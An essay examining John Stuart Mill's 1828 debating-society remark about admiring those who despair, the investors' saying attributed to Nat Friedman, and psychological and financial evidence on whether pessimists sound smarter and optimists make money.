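# "Pessimism Sounds Smarter": Mill's Remark on Despair and the Investors' Saying

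## What Mill said, and how investors came to a similar saying

Technology investors attribute the saying "Pessimists sound smart. Optimists make money" to Nat Friedman, himself a technology investor. The idea that pessimists sound smart is much older. In May 1828 the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, then 21, told a London debating society that many people admire as a sage "not the man who hopes when others despair" but the one "who despairs when others hope." Modern writers on progress and on money like to quote Mill's remark. Some people in technology now use the investors' saying against people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.

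Much confusion about both lines comes from the word "optimism", which has at least three meanings here. It can mean the belief that improvement is possible, the forecast that things will go well, or a willingness to bet money or years of work on success. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The World Might Not Be As Disastrous As We Think It Is*, uses the first meaning when he defines an optimist as someone who thinks the world could be "much, much better" than it is. By that definition, Voltaire's Dr Pangloss is a pessimist, because he thinks this is already the best of all possible worlds.

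Jason Crawford, an essayist on the history and philosophy of progress, separates the second meaning from something close to the third. In *Descriptive vs. prescriptive optimism*, published on The Roots of Progress, he calls expecting a good outcome "descriptive" optimism, and deciding to work on a problem whether the prospects look good or bad "prescriptive" optimism. Crawford says he is a descriptive pessimist about many things, and he hesitates to call himself an optimist without qualification. A person can easily be an optimist in one of the three senses and not in another. An investor can expect a start-up to fail and still buy shares in it, because success would pay many times the stake. A reformer can think a better society is possible and not expect to live in one.

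### The speech on perfectibility

Mill wrote the speech for the London Debating Society's meeting of 2 May 1828. The topic was "perfectibility", by which Mill meant that human beings can improve greatly, morally and intellectually, not that they would ever become flawless. Henry Cole, a contemporary, listed Mill last of five speakers in a note of the evening, so the audience had just heard several of the arguments Mill answers. Mill never published the speech. The political theorist Harold Laski printed it in 1924, half a century after Mill's death, in an edition of the *Autobiography*. The standard text is now in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXVI*.

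Mill opens with mock humility, telling the society that a speaker who wanted to be thought wise and practical would not defend the progress of the human mind at all. Among people who think themselves wise and practical, "it is esteemed a proof of consummate judgment, to despair of doing good." Faced with two explanations of any fact, they pick the one that assumes more folly or more vice. With heavy irony, Mill grants that they never err through too much benevolence. But he says society has less to fear from that error than from its opposite. If people must err, he would rather they not err on the side of selfishness, which is in no danger of running short. His argument is about which mistakes do more harm, so even a reader who found his hopes unfounded could accept it.

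Mill then asks why deriding a grand scheme of improvement, which any fool can do, came to look wise. He answers with a comparison. When dull people meet a man whom no argument ever moves, they credit him with excellent judgment. They have noticed that brilliant people sometimes judge badly, and they conclude that a person with no brilliance must judge well. The inference is invalid, and Mill thinks people make the same one about hope. Because rash hopes sometimes deceive, they conclude that a man with no hopes must be wise. Mill makes his famous remark here, and ends it by explaining that people suppose wisdom to consist in seeing less far than others do, "not in seeing further".

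In modern terms, the admirers mistake the absence of one error for a skill. Someone who never makes a hopeful prediction will never have one fail. His record will look like good judgment, though he could have produced it by following a rule that requires no judgment. This seems a fair point whether or not the hopes in question are sound. However, Mill's only evidence that the admiration happens is his own impression. He says "I *think* I have observed" it.

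Mill believes that, apart from "some highly estimable persons", those who laugh at perfectibility have personal motives. They would get no pleasure from a better humanity. They know that they are doing nothing to bring it about, and since it would be their duty to help if it were possible, they are anxious to find it impossible. They would also like to keep their own faults, so they are unwilling to believe that others could shed theirs.

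Mill also makes a better point, about learning. People ignorant of the world sometimes expect too much of their neighbours, but they are fairly ready to correct the mistake. Worldly people expect too much dishonesty, and they are slower to correct it because they attribute good behaviour to another kind of selfishness. This is a real fault of method, since no behaviour could ever count against their explanation. Mill's claim about the three motives is much weaker. He supports it only with "I believe", and even if he were right about every scoffer in London, it would not follow that the scoffers were wrong. Treating an account of why people hold a belief as proof that the belief is false is the genetic fallacy, and Mill would have committed it if he had stopped here.

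He did not sit down. Well over half of the speech is a separate argument that improvement is possible, and it runs roughly like this:

1. Some people have been highly virtuous.
2. What made them so was good moral education in early life, followed by the steady influence of society and public opinion.
3. So far these two causes have acted together on only a few people.
4. They could act on all of mankind, or on the greater part of it.

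Conclusion: most people could become about as virtuous as the best people have already been.

For the first step, Mill refuses to name anyone because any name would invite quibbles about that person's failings. An opponent would have to maintain that nobody was ever virtuous, and Mill doubts that anyone will. In the third step, he is scathing about the education of his day, which punishes children for particular bad acts but never tries to correct the dispositions behind them. He thinks the education adults get from society is even worse. People imitate whoever holds the means to the great prizes, which are won by wealth in England and by private favour almost everywhere else.

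Mill answers the objection that what works on some people may not work on all. He argues that universal improvement ought to be easier than the improvement that has already happened, because existing virtue developed despite absurd schooling, unjust laws, courts that seem designed to reward insincerity, and political institutions that favour the rich. Without these obstacles, the same causes should produce more virtue.

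Another speaker had argued that vice comes from the passions and that nobody can vanquish the passions. Mill answers that a good education can put every passion to work for morality, so nobody needs to vanquish them. He calls the passions the spring of human life and moral principle only the regulator. He adds that people plainly can master themselves to an astonishing degree. Men have spent their lives on beds of spikes or on the tops of pillars, have swung from hooks drawn through their backs, and have lain down on funeral piles to burn. He says these were ordinary people, in their thousands and millions, rather than heroes or philosophers. Religion, conscience or public opinion must have moved them, he argues. He offers to give up any two of the three if his opponents will grant him the third, though he thinks the motive was most likely public opinion.

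Mill's argument is a pretty strong reply to people who call improvement flatly impossible, because he cites cases and asks his opponents to explain them. But it depends mainly on the second step, where he more or less assumes the answer. He challenges his opponents to say what made virtuous people virtuous, and announces that if they do not answer, he will. Nothing in the speech rules out that temperament was a large part of the cause, or that plenty of people with the same upbringing turned out badly. The example of the men on hooks shows that public opinion can make people do almost anything, but not that it can make them good. Mill sees this, and says that what remains is "simply" to direct public opinion well, though his means of doing so, an education in common sense and political institutions that leave no class able to defy the general public, require rather more than that word suggests.

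Mill's conclusion is also more modest than the claims people now base on it. He tells the society that the difficulties "may be overcome," but he gives no date, makes no forecast and recommends no bet, so he is an optimist in the first sense only. His subject throughout is moral and intellectual improvement, and he does not mention technology or markets. He does mention wealth, counting among the evils of English institutions that they make it "the only acquisition which is desired."

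### How the remark lost its argument

People who quote the remark leave out almost all of this context. A prominent recent example is "Why Is It So Cool to Be Gloomy?", an article by Matt Ridley, the British science writer and author of *The Rational Optimist*, published in *The Wall Street Journal* on 16 November 2018. In the long excerpt in Samizdata's *Why so gloomy?*, Ridley correctly dates the remark to 1828 and uses it to sum up how people cling to pessimism about the state of the world. His main evidence is a survey in which the Swedish statistician Hans Rosling asked whether the share of people in extreme poverty had almost doubled, almost halved or stayed the same over the past twenty years. Only 5% of 1,005 Americans knew that it had almost halved.

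Ridley's version of the quotation ends at "sage", leaving out the clause about not seeing so far. It also omits the "I think" before "I have observed". The subject is different too, since Rosling's question concerns a material trend that has already happened and that people are misinformed about, while Mill was arguing about what human character might become. A tendency to be gloomy also differs from a tendency to admire the gloomy. Ridley's gloss, "It's cool to be gloomy," keeps Mill's point about admiration, but the poverty survey is evidence only that people are gloomy.

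Six weeks later the economist Timothy Taylor quoted the remark on the blog Conversable Economist, crediting Ridley as his source. Taylor went back to the speech and quoted far more of it, including the missing clause and the whole passage on motives. Mill, he wrote, treats the taste for bad news as a sign of foolishness, dullness and even guilt, and "pushes this line harder than I would." Taylor's own, milder view is that a bias towards gloom is an error, just as naivety is, and that moderate hopefulness is in many cases the more perceptive attitude. His extract stops just before Mill's argument from education and public opinion, so its readers would see Mill's diagnosis of his opponents but not his attempt to refute them.

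Taylor's post also shows how the wording changes online. In his copy a large "clan of persons" admires the despairing man, where the *Collected Works* has "class". A few lines earlier the copy has "claim of persons", again for "class", which suggests bad scanning or typing rather than a different manuscript reading. A difference in punctuation also affects the sense. Taylor's copy begins the famous sentence with "In the same manner because people are sometimes deceived by rash hopes", while the *Collected Works* attaches those words to the end of the previous sentence, about men without talent. Taylor's punctuation probably conveys Mill's meaning better, since it makes the comparison between dullness and despair explicit.

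Morgan Housel then brought the remark to a large audience of investors in *The Psychology of Money* (2020), where he dates it to the 1840s. That is at least twelve years too late for the speech, and it cannot be the publication date because the text stayed in manuscript until Laski printed it.

Pinker (2018), in *Enlightenment Now*, makes a similar point by quoting the musical humorist Tom Lehrer: "Always predict the worst, and you'll be hailed as a prophet." He also cites Housel's earlier observation that pessimists sound as if they are trying to help you and optimists as if they are trying to sell you something. This gives listeners a somewhat better reason to distrust optimists than Mill allowed, since optimists sometimes are selling something.

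### Bulls, bears and Nat Friedman

Investors on Wall Street had their own version well before any of these writers: "Bears make headlines, bulls make money." A bull expects stock prices to rise and buys accordingly, and a bear expects them to fall. The saying means that predictions of a crash get into the newspapers, while people who stay invested get rich.

According to *Bears make headlines, bulls make money*, an entry on the etymologist Barry Popik's website, the saying's earliest known printed use is in a column by the financial writer Malcolm Berko in the Wilmington *Star-News* of 30 September 1990. Berko credited it to Bernard Baruch, an American financier and adviser to presidents who had died in 1965. Three years later Berko wrote that he had lunched with Baruch in 1963, just after finishing broker school, and that this was one of Baruch's favourite expressions. That may be true,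 but the attribution rests on Berko alone, and he put it in print 25 years after Baruch's death. By 2006 the investment writer Mark Skousen was calling it an old saying.

In 1994 Sheldon Jacobs published a handbook for mutual fund investors that gave a reason to believe the second half: the market's long-term trend is up. This is optimism in the second sense, a forecast, and it is about the market as a whole. Someone who owns a broad fund and waits can profit from that trend without any special insight. Someone who puts everything into one company can rely on it much less.

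Friedman's version changes both halves of the saying slightly. Bears got headlines, but people can get attention without being thought clever. Friedman's pessimists sound *smart*, which brings the saying much closer to Mill's sage. His optimists are no longer necessarily people who buy and hold shares. Friedman, who used to run the software company GitHub, invests in young technology companies. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, his hosts recall that he and Gross put out a call for AI products in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT launched, when almost nobody was working on them. This is optimism in the third sense, a bet on something that did not yet exist.

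The line seems to have reached a wider readership through Crawford, who used it as the epigraph to The Roots of Progress' *Why pessimism sounds smart* in spring 2022. Crawford is a leading figure in progress studies, a movement of writers and researchers who want to know what causes material and scientific progress and would like more of it. He credits the words to "Nat Friedman (quoted by Patrick)" without giving Patrick's surname or the date or occasion of the remark. Patrick is almost certainly Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, who coined the term "progress studies" with the economist Tyler Cowen in 2019 and was one of the hosts who interviewed Friedman and Gross. Friedman must have said it by spring 2022, and may have said it much earlier.

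There is no good evidence that the venture capitalists got their saying from Mill's remark to the debating society. Crawford's essay does not mention Mill, and neither does Popik's entry on bulls and bears. Friedman could have adapted the Wall Street saying, or he could have noticed the same thing himself, as Lehrer apparently did. The second half of the saying, that optimists make money, does not come from Mill, who promised the hopeful man no reward. Crawford tries to explain why pessimism sounds smart, but he offers no evidence for the second half.

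## Why pessimism can sound smarter, and what experiments show

Crawford is one of several writers who have tried to explain why gloom sounds clever. The longest list of reasons is Housel's, in an essay for the Motley Fool that rightthiruvalla reposted as *pessimism sounds so smart* (2016). He gives five:

- Optimists seem not to have noticed the risks.
- Bad news about the world gives people an excuse for their own failures.
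- Pessimism calls for action ("SELL, GET OUT, RUN"), while optimism mostly means carrying on as before.
- Optimism sounds like a sales pitch, and pessimism sounds like someone trying to help.
- Pessimists extend present trends without allowing for how markets adapt, so their warnings start from reasonable analysis.

The excuse and the call to action might make people listen to a pessimist, but only the other three are reasons to think him clever. A speaker who lists dangers has at least shown that he looked for them. Housel thinks audiences are wrong to assume that the optimist did not look. He says most optimists expect recessions, wars and pandemics, and arrange their savings and careers to get through them. In Collab Fund's *The Seduction of Pessimism*, he adds that optimists and pessimists often just have different time horizons. Shocks are more frequent and more recent than long-term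 gains, so the pessimist's examples come to mind more easily.

Housel's example of failing to allow for adaptation is a 2008 forecast by the environmentalist Lester Brown. Brown wrote that China would need 98 million barrels of oil a day by 2030, when the whole world was producing 85 million and "may never produce much more than that." High prices then pushed producers to find new drilling techniques, and by 2015 the world was producing 96 million barrels a day. Brown was clearly wrong about the ceiling on supply, but 96 million is still less than his scenario required for China alone, so the production figures do not show that the world could have met that demand. A better reply is that high prices would also have made China buy less. People who admired Brown's arithmetic in 2008 were right that it was correct, but he had not allowed for how producers and buyers would respond to high prices.

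Pinker puts more of the blame on the news. A disaster can happen in a day, but a rise in life expectancy takes decades, so daily reporting covers the disaster and misses the rise. He borrows the peace researcher Johan Galtung's idea that a newspaper published once every fifty years would report the rise and leave out the scandals. People then judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples, a habit that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic. For example, Americans believe that tornadoes kill more people than asthma does, though asthma kills over 4,000 Americans a year and tornadoes only about 50. This explains why people are gloomy, but not why they admire gloomy speakers. Presumably, a speaker who confirms what the audience already believes seems well informed.

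Pinker also attributes pessimism's appeal directly to prestige. In a passage quoted in Quartz's *Knee-jerk cynicism is a failure of critical reasoning*, he says that people have linked pessimism with "moral seriousness" since the Hebrew prophets, and that intellectuals know they can win "instant gravitas" by treating an unsolved problem as a symptom of a sick society. Like Mill, he offers this as an observation. Quartz's reviewer objects that Pinker never considers whether overreaction helped bring about some of the improvements he celebrates, such as young people's weaker attachment to material things after years of environmental campaigning. If it did, some warnings look foolish afterwards only because people acted on them.

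### Crawford's argument from proven reserves

Crawford argues that pessimism can sound smarter because it follows from counting only on proven solutions. No existing resource or technology can keep an economy growing forever, and the hardest problems are hard because nobody knows how to solve them. Someone who relies only on proven solutions must therefore expect growth to level off. Expecting anything better means counting on breakthroughs that nobody can yet name, which sounds naive.

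Oil shows how this works. "Proven reserves" are, roughly, the oil that companies have already found and can extract at a profit with current methods and prices. Suppose a country has 1,000 barrels of proven reserves and burns 25 a year. Dividing reserves by annual use gives forty years until the oil runs out, and any finite reserve will give some such date. But if companies prove another 25 barrels every year, the answer will still be forty years next year and the year after. The division is correct, but the forecast is wrong each time because it counts future discoveries as zero, which is usually too low but is the only figure a cautious analyst can document.

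When a resource does run short, Crawford points to substitutes. The Haber-Bosch process, which makes fertiliser using nitrogen from the air, ended the dependence on guano. Kerosene replaced whale oil, and plastic replaced ivory. He thinks people make the same mistake when they say the world is running out of ideas, because they look at established industries, which do slow down, and cannot see the fields that new insights will open.

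Crawford recognises that he cannot justify optimism by citing particular future technologies, since those are unproven by definition. He needs a premise about what causes progress, so he draws on the physicist David Deutsch's view of humans as "universal explainers". If progress comes mainly from human choice and effort, people can go on producing it. Crawford accepts that pessimism would be logical if the progress of the last few centuries was luck, because the luck would probably end.

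This premise is too weak to support a forecast, because effort may be the main cause of progress and still fail on a particular problem, or succeed too late. Crawford concludes only that whether progress continues "is up to us", which is closer to saying that improvement is possible than to predicting it. His examples all ended well, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a substitute arrives in time. But his account of why the pessimist sounds sober is probably the best of the three, partly because it does not assume, as Mill's did, that the audience is dull or guilty. It relies on a real difference between the two positions, since the pessimist can show his evidence while the optimist cannot name the invention.

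### Harsh critics and clever cynics

The best-known experiment on the question is by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, and the writer Clive Thompson describes it in an account excerpted on The Dish. Amabile took two book reviews by the same reviewer from one issue of *The New York Times*, removed the reviewer's name, and edited each review into a positive and a negative version. She showed excerpts to 55 students and asked them to judge the reviewer's intelligence. Amabile told Thompson that the students thought the negative reviewer was smarter "by a lot". Most also thought the negative reviewer was more competent. The students thought the negative reviewer was less warm and more cruel, too.

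*Brilliant but Cruel* (Amabile, 1983) reports two studies, which used excerpts from real reviews as well as edited ones. Readers rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent even where independent judges had found the positive review more forceful and better in content. This is good evidence that the tone itself had an effect. But the body of evidence is small and old, and Amabile acknowledged that earlier research using different methods had produced apparently contradictory results.

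Progress Focused's *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes two companion experiments that Amabile and Glazebrook published in 1982. People became more critical when they felt unsure of their intellectual standing or expected an audience of higher status. So some people seem to use harshness to look clever, and Amabile's students would have seen them that way.

A harsh review differs from a gloomy forecast, though. The critic finds faults in a book that already exists, which takes some knowledge of what a good book would be like, whereas a forecaster has no finished object to judge. The critic also attacks somebody, which is probably why the students found the reviewer cruel, while a person can predict a recession without being unkind to anyone. A harsh critic can also be an optimist who despises every novel published this year but expects better ones next year.

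In a study also described by Progress Focused, the management researcher Justin Berg asked circus professionals to predict how well new acts would do with audiences, then checked the predictions against ratings from a large group of audience members. Managers, whose job is to pick acts, did no better than laypeople and undervalued the most novel acts. Performers who create acts predicted their colleagues' success more accurately but overrated their own acts. This suggests that people who select ideas for a living can be too hard on new ones. But Berg did not measure whether undervaluing new acts made the managers seem smarter, and the performers' predictions about their own acts show that optimists can be wrong too.

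Psychologists have better evidence about cynics, meaning people who believe that self-interest lies behind all human action. In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) described a cynical and an "idealistic" person to 195 online participants and asked which would do better at various tasks and ability tests. Participants picked the cynic 70% of the time for intellectual work, such as solving a maths problem, but only 6% of the time for social tasks, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager. Participants who were not cynical themselves gave much the same answers.

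The effect was much weaker in a second study. The researchers left out the social tasks, in case the contrast with them had exaggerated the result, and varied which character appeared on the left. They also called the non-cynic's views "positive", since "idealistic" might suggest gullibility. The cynic's share of the intellectual work was now 56%. Among 137 German students it was 62%. When 152 British adults could choose any blend of the two characters, their ideal person for intellectual tasks was 56% cynic. The prejudice in favour of cynics thus appeared in three countries, but it is often slight.

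Stavrova and Ehlebracht then tested whether cynics really are cleverer and found that on average they are not. Among 9,197 German adults, the correlation between cynicism and an index of cognitive tests was −0.25. That accounts for only about 6% of the variation between people, so many cynics are still clever. Among 879 young Germans, those who had done better on an ability test at 16 to 18 were somewhat less cynical when asked one to seven years later. In survey data on about 190,000 people in 30 countries, cynicism had an average correlation of −0.16 with literacy and the same with numeracy.

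The link also depended on where people lived. Able people were more cynical in countries with more corruption and weaker courts, where cynicism is more often justified, while the least able were about equally cynical everywhere. These results don't show that cynicism makes people less able. Education may lead to a safer life among more trustworthy people, and so to less cynicism.

One explanation Stavrova and Ehlebracht offer for the illusion is very close to Mill's. A person who refuses to trust anyone is rarely cheated, and almost never finds out what he missed. Observers see that he avoids losses and take this for skill. Stavrova and Ehlebracht quote Mill's speech, though not the famous remark. Their results fit Mill well, since his subject was people's low opinion of human nature, but they fit the investors' saying less well, because someone can think highly of other people and still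 expect the price of oil to double.

### Warnings of danger

The experiments closest to the investors' saying test whether people who give warnings seem more competent. For *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence*, Boyer and Parren (2015) wrote pairs of short product descriptions, supposedly by employees of the businesses selling the products. The two texts in each pair differed in one important sentence. In the pair about installing a computer program, one text warned that pressing certain keys might damage the hard disk, while the other said that the program would check the disk's condition. Participants chose which author seemed more competent. Of the 111 people included in the analysis, 73% chose the author who mentioned danger for a trek in the Amazon, 68.5% for the computer program and 56% for a stew.

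The researchers tested these percentages against a chance rate of one third, because "don't know" was also an option. Hardly anyone chose it, so one half is a fairer benchmark. Against one half, the result for the stew could easily be luck, unlike the results for the trek and the program.

Boyer and Parren next replaced the neutral sentence with a negative one that mentioned no danger, such as a complaint that the software took a long time to master. Between 60% and 73% of participants still chose the author who gave the warning. That advantage should have shrunk if negativity alone made people sound competent, so the result complicates the idea that gloom in general sounds smart. It also counts against one version of Housel's sales-pitch explanation, in which an employee gains credit by admitting something bad about the product, because both authors did that.

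The participants may also have been reasonable. Someone who knows which keys will wreck a hard disk knows something useful, and readers should rate his expertise more highly for it. A forecast that an industry will collapse gives listeners no comparable evidence of knowledge until they see whether the industry collapses.

*Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* (Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete, 2014) reports two American studies in which people believed claims about hazards more readily than claims about benefits. The effect was strongest among those who think the world is dangerous. Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer, in an abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution (2017), report that people prefer to pass on information about threats even when the threat is very unlikely. Both findings help explain why alarming forecasts spread, but a claim can spread without making the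 people who repeat it seem wise.

None of the participants in these experiments read a gloomy and a hopeful forecast about a technology and then judged which forecaster sounded more intelligent. A researcher could test this without much difficulty by writing two forecasts for batteries or gene therapy from the same data, one gloomy and one hopeful, but equally detailed and confident. Until someone does this, the first half of the investors' saying is a plausible extension of results about reviewers, cynics and warnings.

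### When people recommend optimism

Some findings seem to conflict with the idea that pessimism sounds smarter. In *Prescribed Optimism*, Armor, Massey and Sackett (2008) gave 383 participants stories about a financial investment, an application for an academic award, a surgical operation or a dinner party. They asked a third of the participants whether the main character ought to be pessimistic, accurate or optimistic about the outcome, on a scale from −4 to +4 with accuracy at zero. The average recommendation was +1.12, with 32.3% of answers favoring moderate optimism and 17.7% favoring accuracy. Other participants, asked what people actually predict, gave an average of +0.82. So people apparently think that others are more optimistic than is accurate, and should be even more optimistic. Even the participants who scored as pessimists on a personality test recommended optimism.

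*Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports two direct replications that supported this result. But Miller and colleagues suspected that the answers depended too much on the word "optimistic". They put the original question to half of 331 students, who again recommended optimism. They asked the other half whether the character should underestimate or overestimate the *likelihood* of success, and those students recommended a slight underestimate. People seem to want others to have a hopeful attitude and a cautious estimate of their chances, which are compatible.

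People also vary their advice with the situation. Tenney, Logg and Moore, in *Too optimistic about optimism*, found that participants recommended more optimism to someone carrying out a decision than to someone still making it. So they may recommend optimism to one person and admire pessimism in another. A patient's friends may want her to be hopeful about her recovery and still think the surgeon who lists the complications is the cleverest person in the room. Armor and colleagues asked what attitude would be best for someone to have, not who seemed intelligent.

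Pessimists may also sound smart because, on some subjects, smart people are less optimistic. Dawson (2023), in *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life*, used a British survey that asked 36,312 people, year after year, whether they expected to be better or worse off in twelve months. He compared each answer with the later change in their household income, after inflation, counting a rise of more than 5% as better off and a fall of more than 5% as worse off. Other things equal, people who scored highest on tests of memory, verbal fluency and reasoning were 22% more likely to be realistic than those who scored lowest, and 34.8% less likely to be unrealistically optimistic. They were also 53.2% more likely to be too pessimistic.

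That last figure sounds gloomier than it is, because nearly three-quarters of the pessimistic errors across the whole sample came from people who expected no change and then did better. Still, Dawson's results give a listener some reason to associate unrealistic hopes with lower ability, at least where personal finances are concerned. They do not conflict with the results on cynicism, since a person can trust the neighbours and doubt that a pay rise is coming. We can infer little from them about forecasts for a whole society, since people often expect different things for themselves and for their country. Pinker notes that for more than two decades Europeans told pollsters that their own finances would improve and their country's would get worse.

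If pessimism earns undeserved prestige, a listener should discount only that prestige. Suppose the data on oil would persuade a careful reader that a serious shortage has a 20% chance, but a grave and learned speaker has persuaded her that the chance is 35%. Once she notices the effect of the speaker's manner, she should go back to 20%. Dropping to 5% because pessimists always sound clever would repeat the genetic fallacy and ignore the data. Brown's forecast went wrong because he assumed that oil production could hardly grow, and anyone who wanted to show that mistake in 2008 had to argue about drilling and prices.

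## Do optimists make money?

The second half of the investors' saying is about profit, and an investor can profit while being wrong most of the time. Suppose a bet gains an amount G with probability p and otherwise loses an amount L. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is pG − (1 − p)L. This can be positive even when p is very small, if G is large enough.

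Suppose an investor puts 1 into each of 100 start-ups. Each has a 10% chance of a net gain of 19, and otherwise she loses her stake. A pessimist who predicts that every start-up will fail is right 90 times on average. The investor loses 90 on those failures but gains 190 on the ten successes, for an average profit of 100, or 1 per start-up. If the start-ups succeed or fail independently, she has about a 2% chance of losing money overall, which happens only when fewer than five succeed.

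The investor could accept the pessimist's forecast for each start-up and still make all the same bets. A hopeful forecast could ruin her plan. With these payoffs she breaks even when 5% of the start-ups succeed. If she believes each has a 10% chance and the true chance is 4%, she will expect to double her money on average but will lose 20% of it.

Some people who repeat the idea concede that the pessimists are usually right. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told a podcast in October 2023 that one of his favourite sayings is "optimists tend to be successful and pessimists tend to be right." Mollman's *Mark Zuckerberg thinks pessimists 'tend to be right'* also quotes him as saying that the reasons people give against a new idea are "probably true". Zuckerberg argues that optimism matters for motivation, because nobody will work on something they believe cannot be done. That seems right, but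 motivation only requires believing that success is possible. A founder can know that her chance is one in ten and work hard anyway.

Mollman also tells of Andrew Chen, an investor who met the Facebook team when it had about 12 people and decided not to invest. Chen later wrote that they "didn't know much about advertising". That may well have been true, but by his own account he missed that Facebook could become bigger than Yahoo or AOL. In terms of the formula, his worst mistake was probably about G rather than p.

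### Owning the whole market

The evidence for the saying is strongest for people who own a broad index fund, which holds shares in most of the companies in a market. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026) calculate in the *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, published by the bank UBS, that American shares returned 6.6% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2025, compared with 1.6% for government bonds and 0.5% for Treasury bills. After inflation, a dollar put into shares in 1900 grew to $3,296, and a dollar in bonds grew to $7.50. Shares also did best in all 21 countries with continuous records, though often by less. Spanish shares returned 3.7% a year, according to Ara's *In the long run, the stock market always wins* (2026).

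The same three researchers called their 2002 book *Triumph of the Optimists*. Dimson says in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Understanding market cycles through history* that the title drew attention to the rewards of investing "optimistically" in commercial and industrial companies. But an index investor does not need to be very optimistic, because Dimson and colleagues treat the extra return as a reward for bearing risk, and people can bear risk without feeling hopeful. Someone whose employer puts part of her wages into an index fund every month will earn the same return whether she expects a boom or a crash, as long as she does not sell.

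Investors also need more than a correct forecast of which industries or countries will grow. Railways made up 63% of the American stock market in 1900 and make up less than 1% today, yet railway shares have beaten both the market and shares in the newer forms of transport that competed with them. Emerging markets, which investors associate with fast growth, returned 6.9% a year before inflation from 1900 to 2025, while developed markets returned 8.5%. Emerging markets did better after 1960, but Dimson says that strong economic growth does not typically lead to higher share returns in the following years. One likely reason is that buyers who expect growth bid up the price in advance, so an optimistic forecast makes money only if it is correct and more optimistic than the expectations already reflected in the price.

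The 21 unbroken records are also a favourable sample. They have survivorship bias, because records often break off in the places where investors did worst. When the latest yearbook came out, Investment Officer noted that Russian shareholders lost everything in 1917 and again in 2022, and that Chinese shareholders did in 1949.

Anarkulova, Cederburg and O'Doherty (2021), in *Stocks for the Long Run?*, tried to remove this bias. They collected about 2,700 years of returns from 39 developed countries, including periods of war, hyperinflation and closed stock exchanges. They judged whether a country was developed by how it would have looked at the time, so countries that later declined stayed in the sample. They then simulated many thirty-year investments by sampling this record at random. Investors lost money after inflation in 12.1% of cases, whereas American data alone would have given a risk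 of 1.2%. The worst 5% of investors ended with 47 cents or less for each dollar invested.

Japan had the world's largest stock market at the end of 1989, and its shares lost 21% after inflation over the next thirty years. With a one-in-eight chance of loss, a shareholder is still far more likely to gain than to lose, and the simulated investors each held shares from only one country, which is riskier than investing around the world. But anyone who relied on American history alone would underestimate the chance of a loss by a factor of about ten.

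### Founders

Optimism is worse financially for people who start businesses than for people who own index funds. *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, 2019) compared Britons' yearly forecasts of their own finances with their later reports of how things had turned out, from 1991 to 2008. It classed people as optimists if their expectations regularly exceeded the results. The researchers measured optimism while everyone was still an employee, then compared 618 people who later started businesses with 7,367 who stayed in paid work. Among the business owners, those with above-average optimism earned about 30% less than those with below-average optimism, after adjusting for what they had earned as employees.

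Dawson and colleagues explain this mainly by who decides to start a business. Suppose someone earns £2,000 a month in a job and would earn £1,700 from the business they have in mind. A realist would keep the job, but an optimist who overestimates business income by £500 would expect £2,200 and resign. Optimists therefore pursue ideas that realists reject, and these weaker ideas lower their average earnings. Consistent with this, people one standard deviation more optimistic were about a fifth more likely to start a business.

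Employees, on the other hand, went on to earn 2.8% more for each standard deviation of optimism. The researchers attribute this to measurement error rather than to any benefit of optimism. A person who forecasts accurately and then has an unlucky year looks like an optimist in the data, and her income tends to recover afterwards.

Among owners, each standard deviation of optimism went with £283 a month less in earnings, but the standard error was £143, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice as large. The gap between owners and employees is statistically firmer. A more serious limitation is that most of these businesses were very different from the companies Friedman invests in. Earnings also leave out any money an owner makes by selling the business, which is how technology founders usually get rich. Above the 90th percentile, owners earned more than employees, and that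 is where founders backed by venture capital aim to be.

Even so, a founder is in a much worse position than the investor with 100 stakes, because she has only one company. If its chance of success is 10%, she will probably fail, however good the bet is on average. Her investors can spread their money over many founders and need only a few to succeed. Investors can therefore make money from founders' optimism even if most of the founders would have earned more in a job.

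### Households

Among ordinary savers, mild optimism is associated with sensible behaviour, but strong optimism is not. Puri and Robinson (2005), in *Optimism and Economic Choice*, measured optimism using people's answers to a question about how long they expected to live, taken from an American survey of household finances. They subtracted from each answer the lifespan that statistical tables predicted for someone of the same age, sex, race, education and smoking habits, and counted any excess as optimism. Among business students, this measure had a correlation of over 0.45 with a standard psychological test of optimism.

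Duke University's *The Economic Power -- and Pitfalls -- of Optimism* (2007) describes published results showing that optimists in general worked longer hours, saved more and were more likely to pay their credit card balances on time. The most extreme 5% of optimists, who expected to live about twenty years longer than the tables predicted, worked fewer hours, saved less, were less likely to pay off their cards and were more likely to be day traders. Someone who expects a long retirement has a good reason to save for it, whatever her general outlook, so planning could explain part of the result for moderate optimists. It cannot explain why the extreme optimists, who expected the longest lives, saved less.

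Puri and Robinson also found that optimists preferred picking individual stocks, but did not put a larger portion of their investments into stocks overall. This does not suggest that optimists earned more from the stock market's extra return. They mostly took on the additional risk of choosing particular companies.

The largest study, Gladstone and Pomerance's *A Glass Half Full of Money* (2025), is more favourable to optimism. It combined data on 143,461 people in several countries and found that optimists saved more over time, even after controlling for demographic, psychological and financial differences. The link was stronger among people on low incomes. Saving is hard on a low income, and believing in a better future probably helps. Some of the link may exist because having savings makes people more hopeful, although Gladstone and Pomerance tried to reduce this problem by following the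 same people over time.

These results are compatible with the poor earnings of optimistic founders, because the two studies measured different things. Gladstone and Pomerance measured a general tendency to expect good things, which may be accurate in a person whose life is going well, while Dawson and colleagues measured mistaken expectations. The optimists in the savings study also made money by spending less than they earned, a cautious method that is hardly what investors mean by the saying.

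### Famous optimists and forgotten ones

Much of the saying's appeal comes from famous founders, nearly all of whom were optimists in the sense of being willing to bet, but the founders who failed were optimists in the same sense. Dimson says in the Cambridge Judge Business School article that Britain had perhaps 100 carmakers at the start of the twentieth century and that only a handful survived. The founders of the others presumably expected to succeed too.

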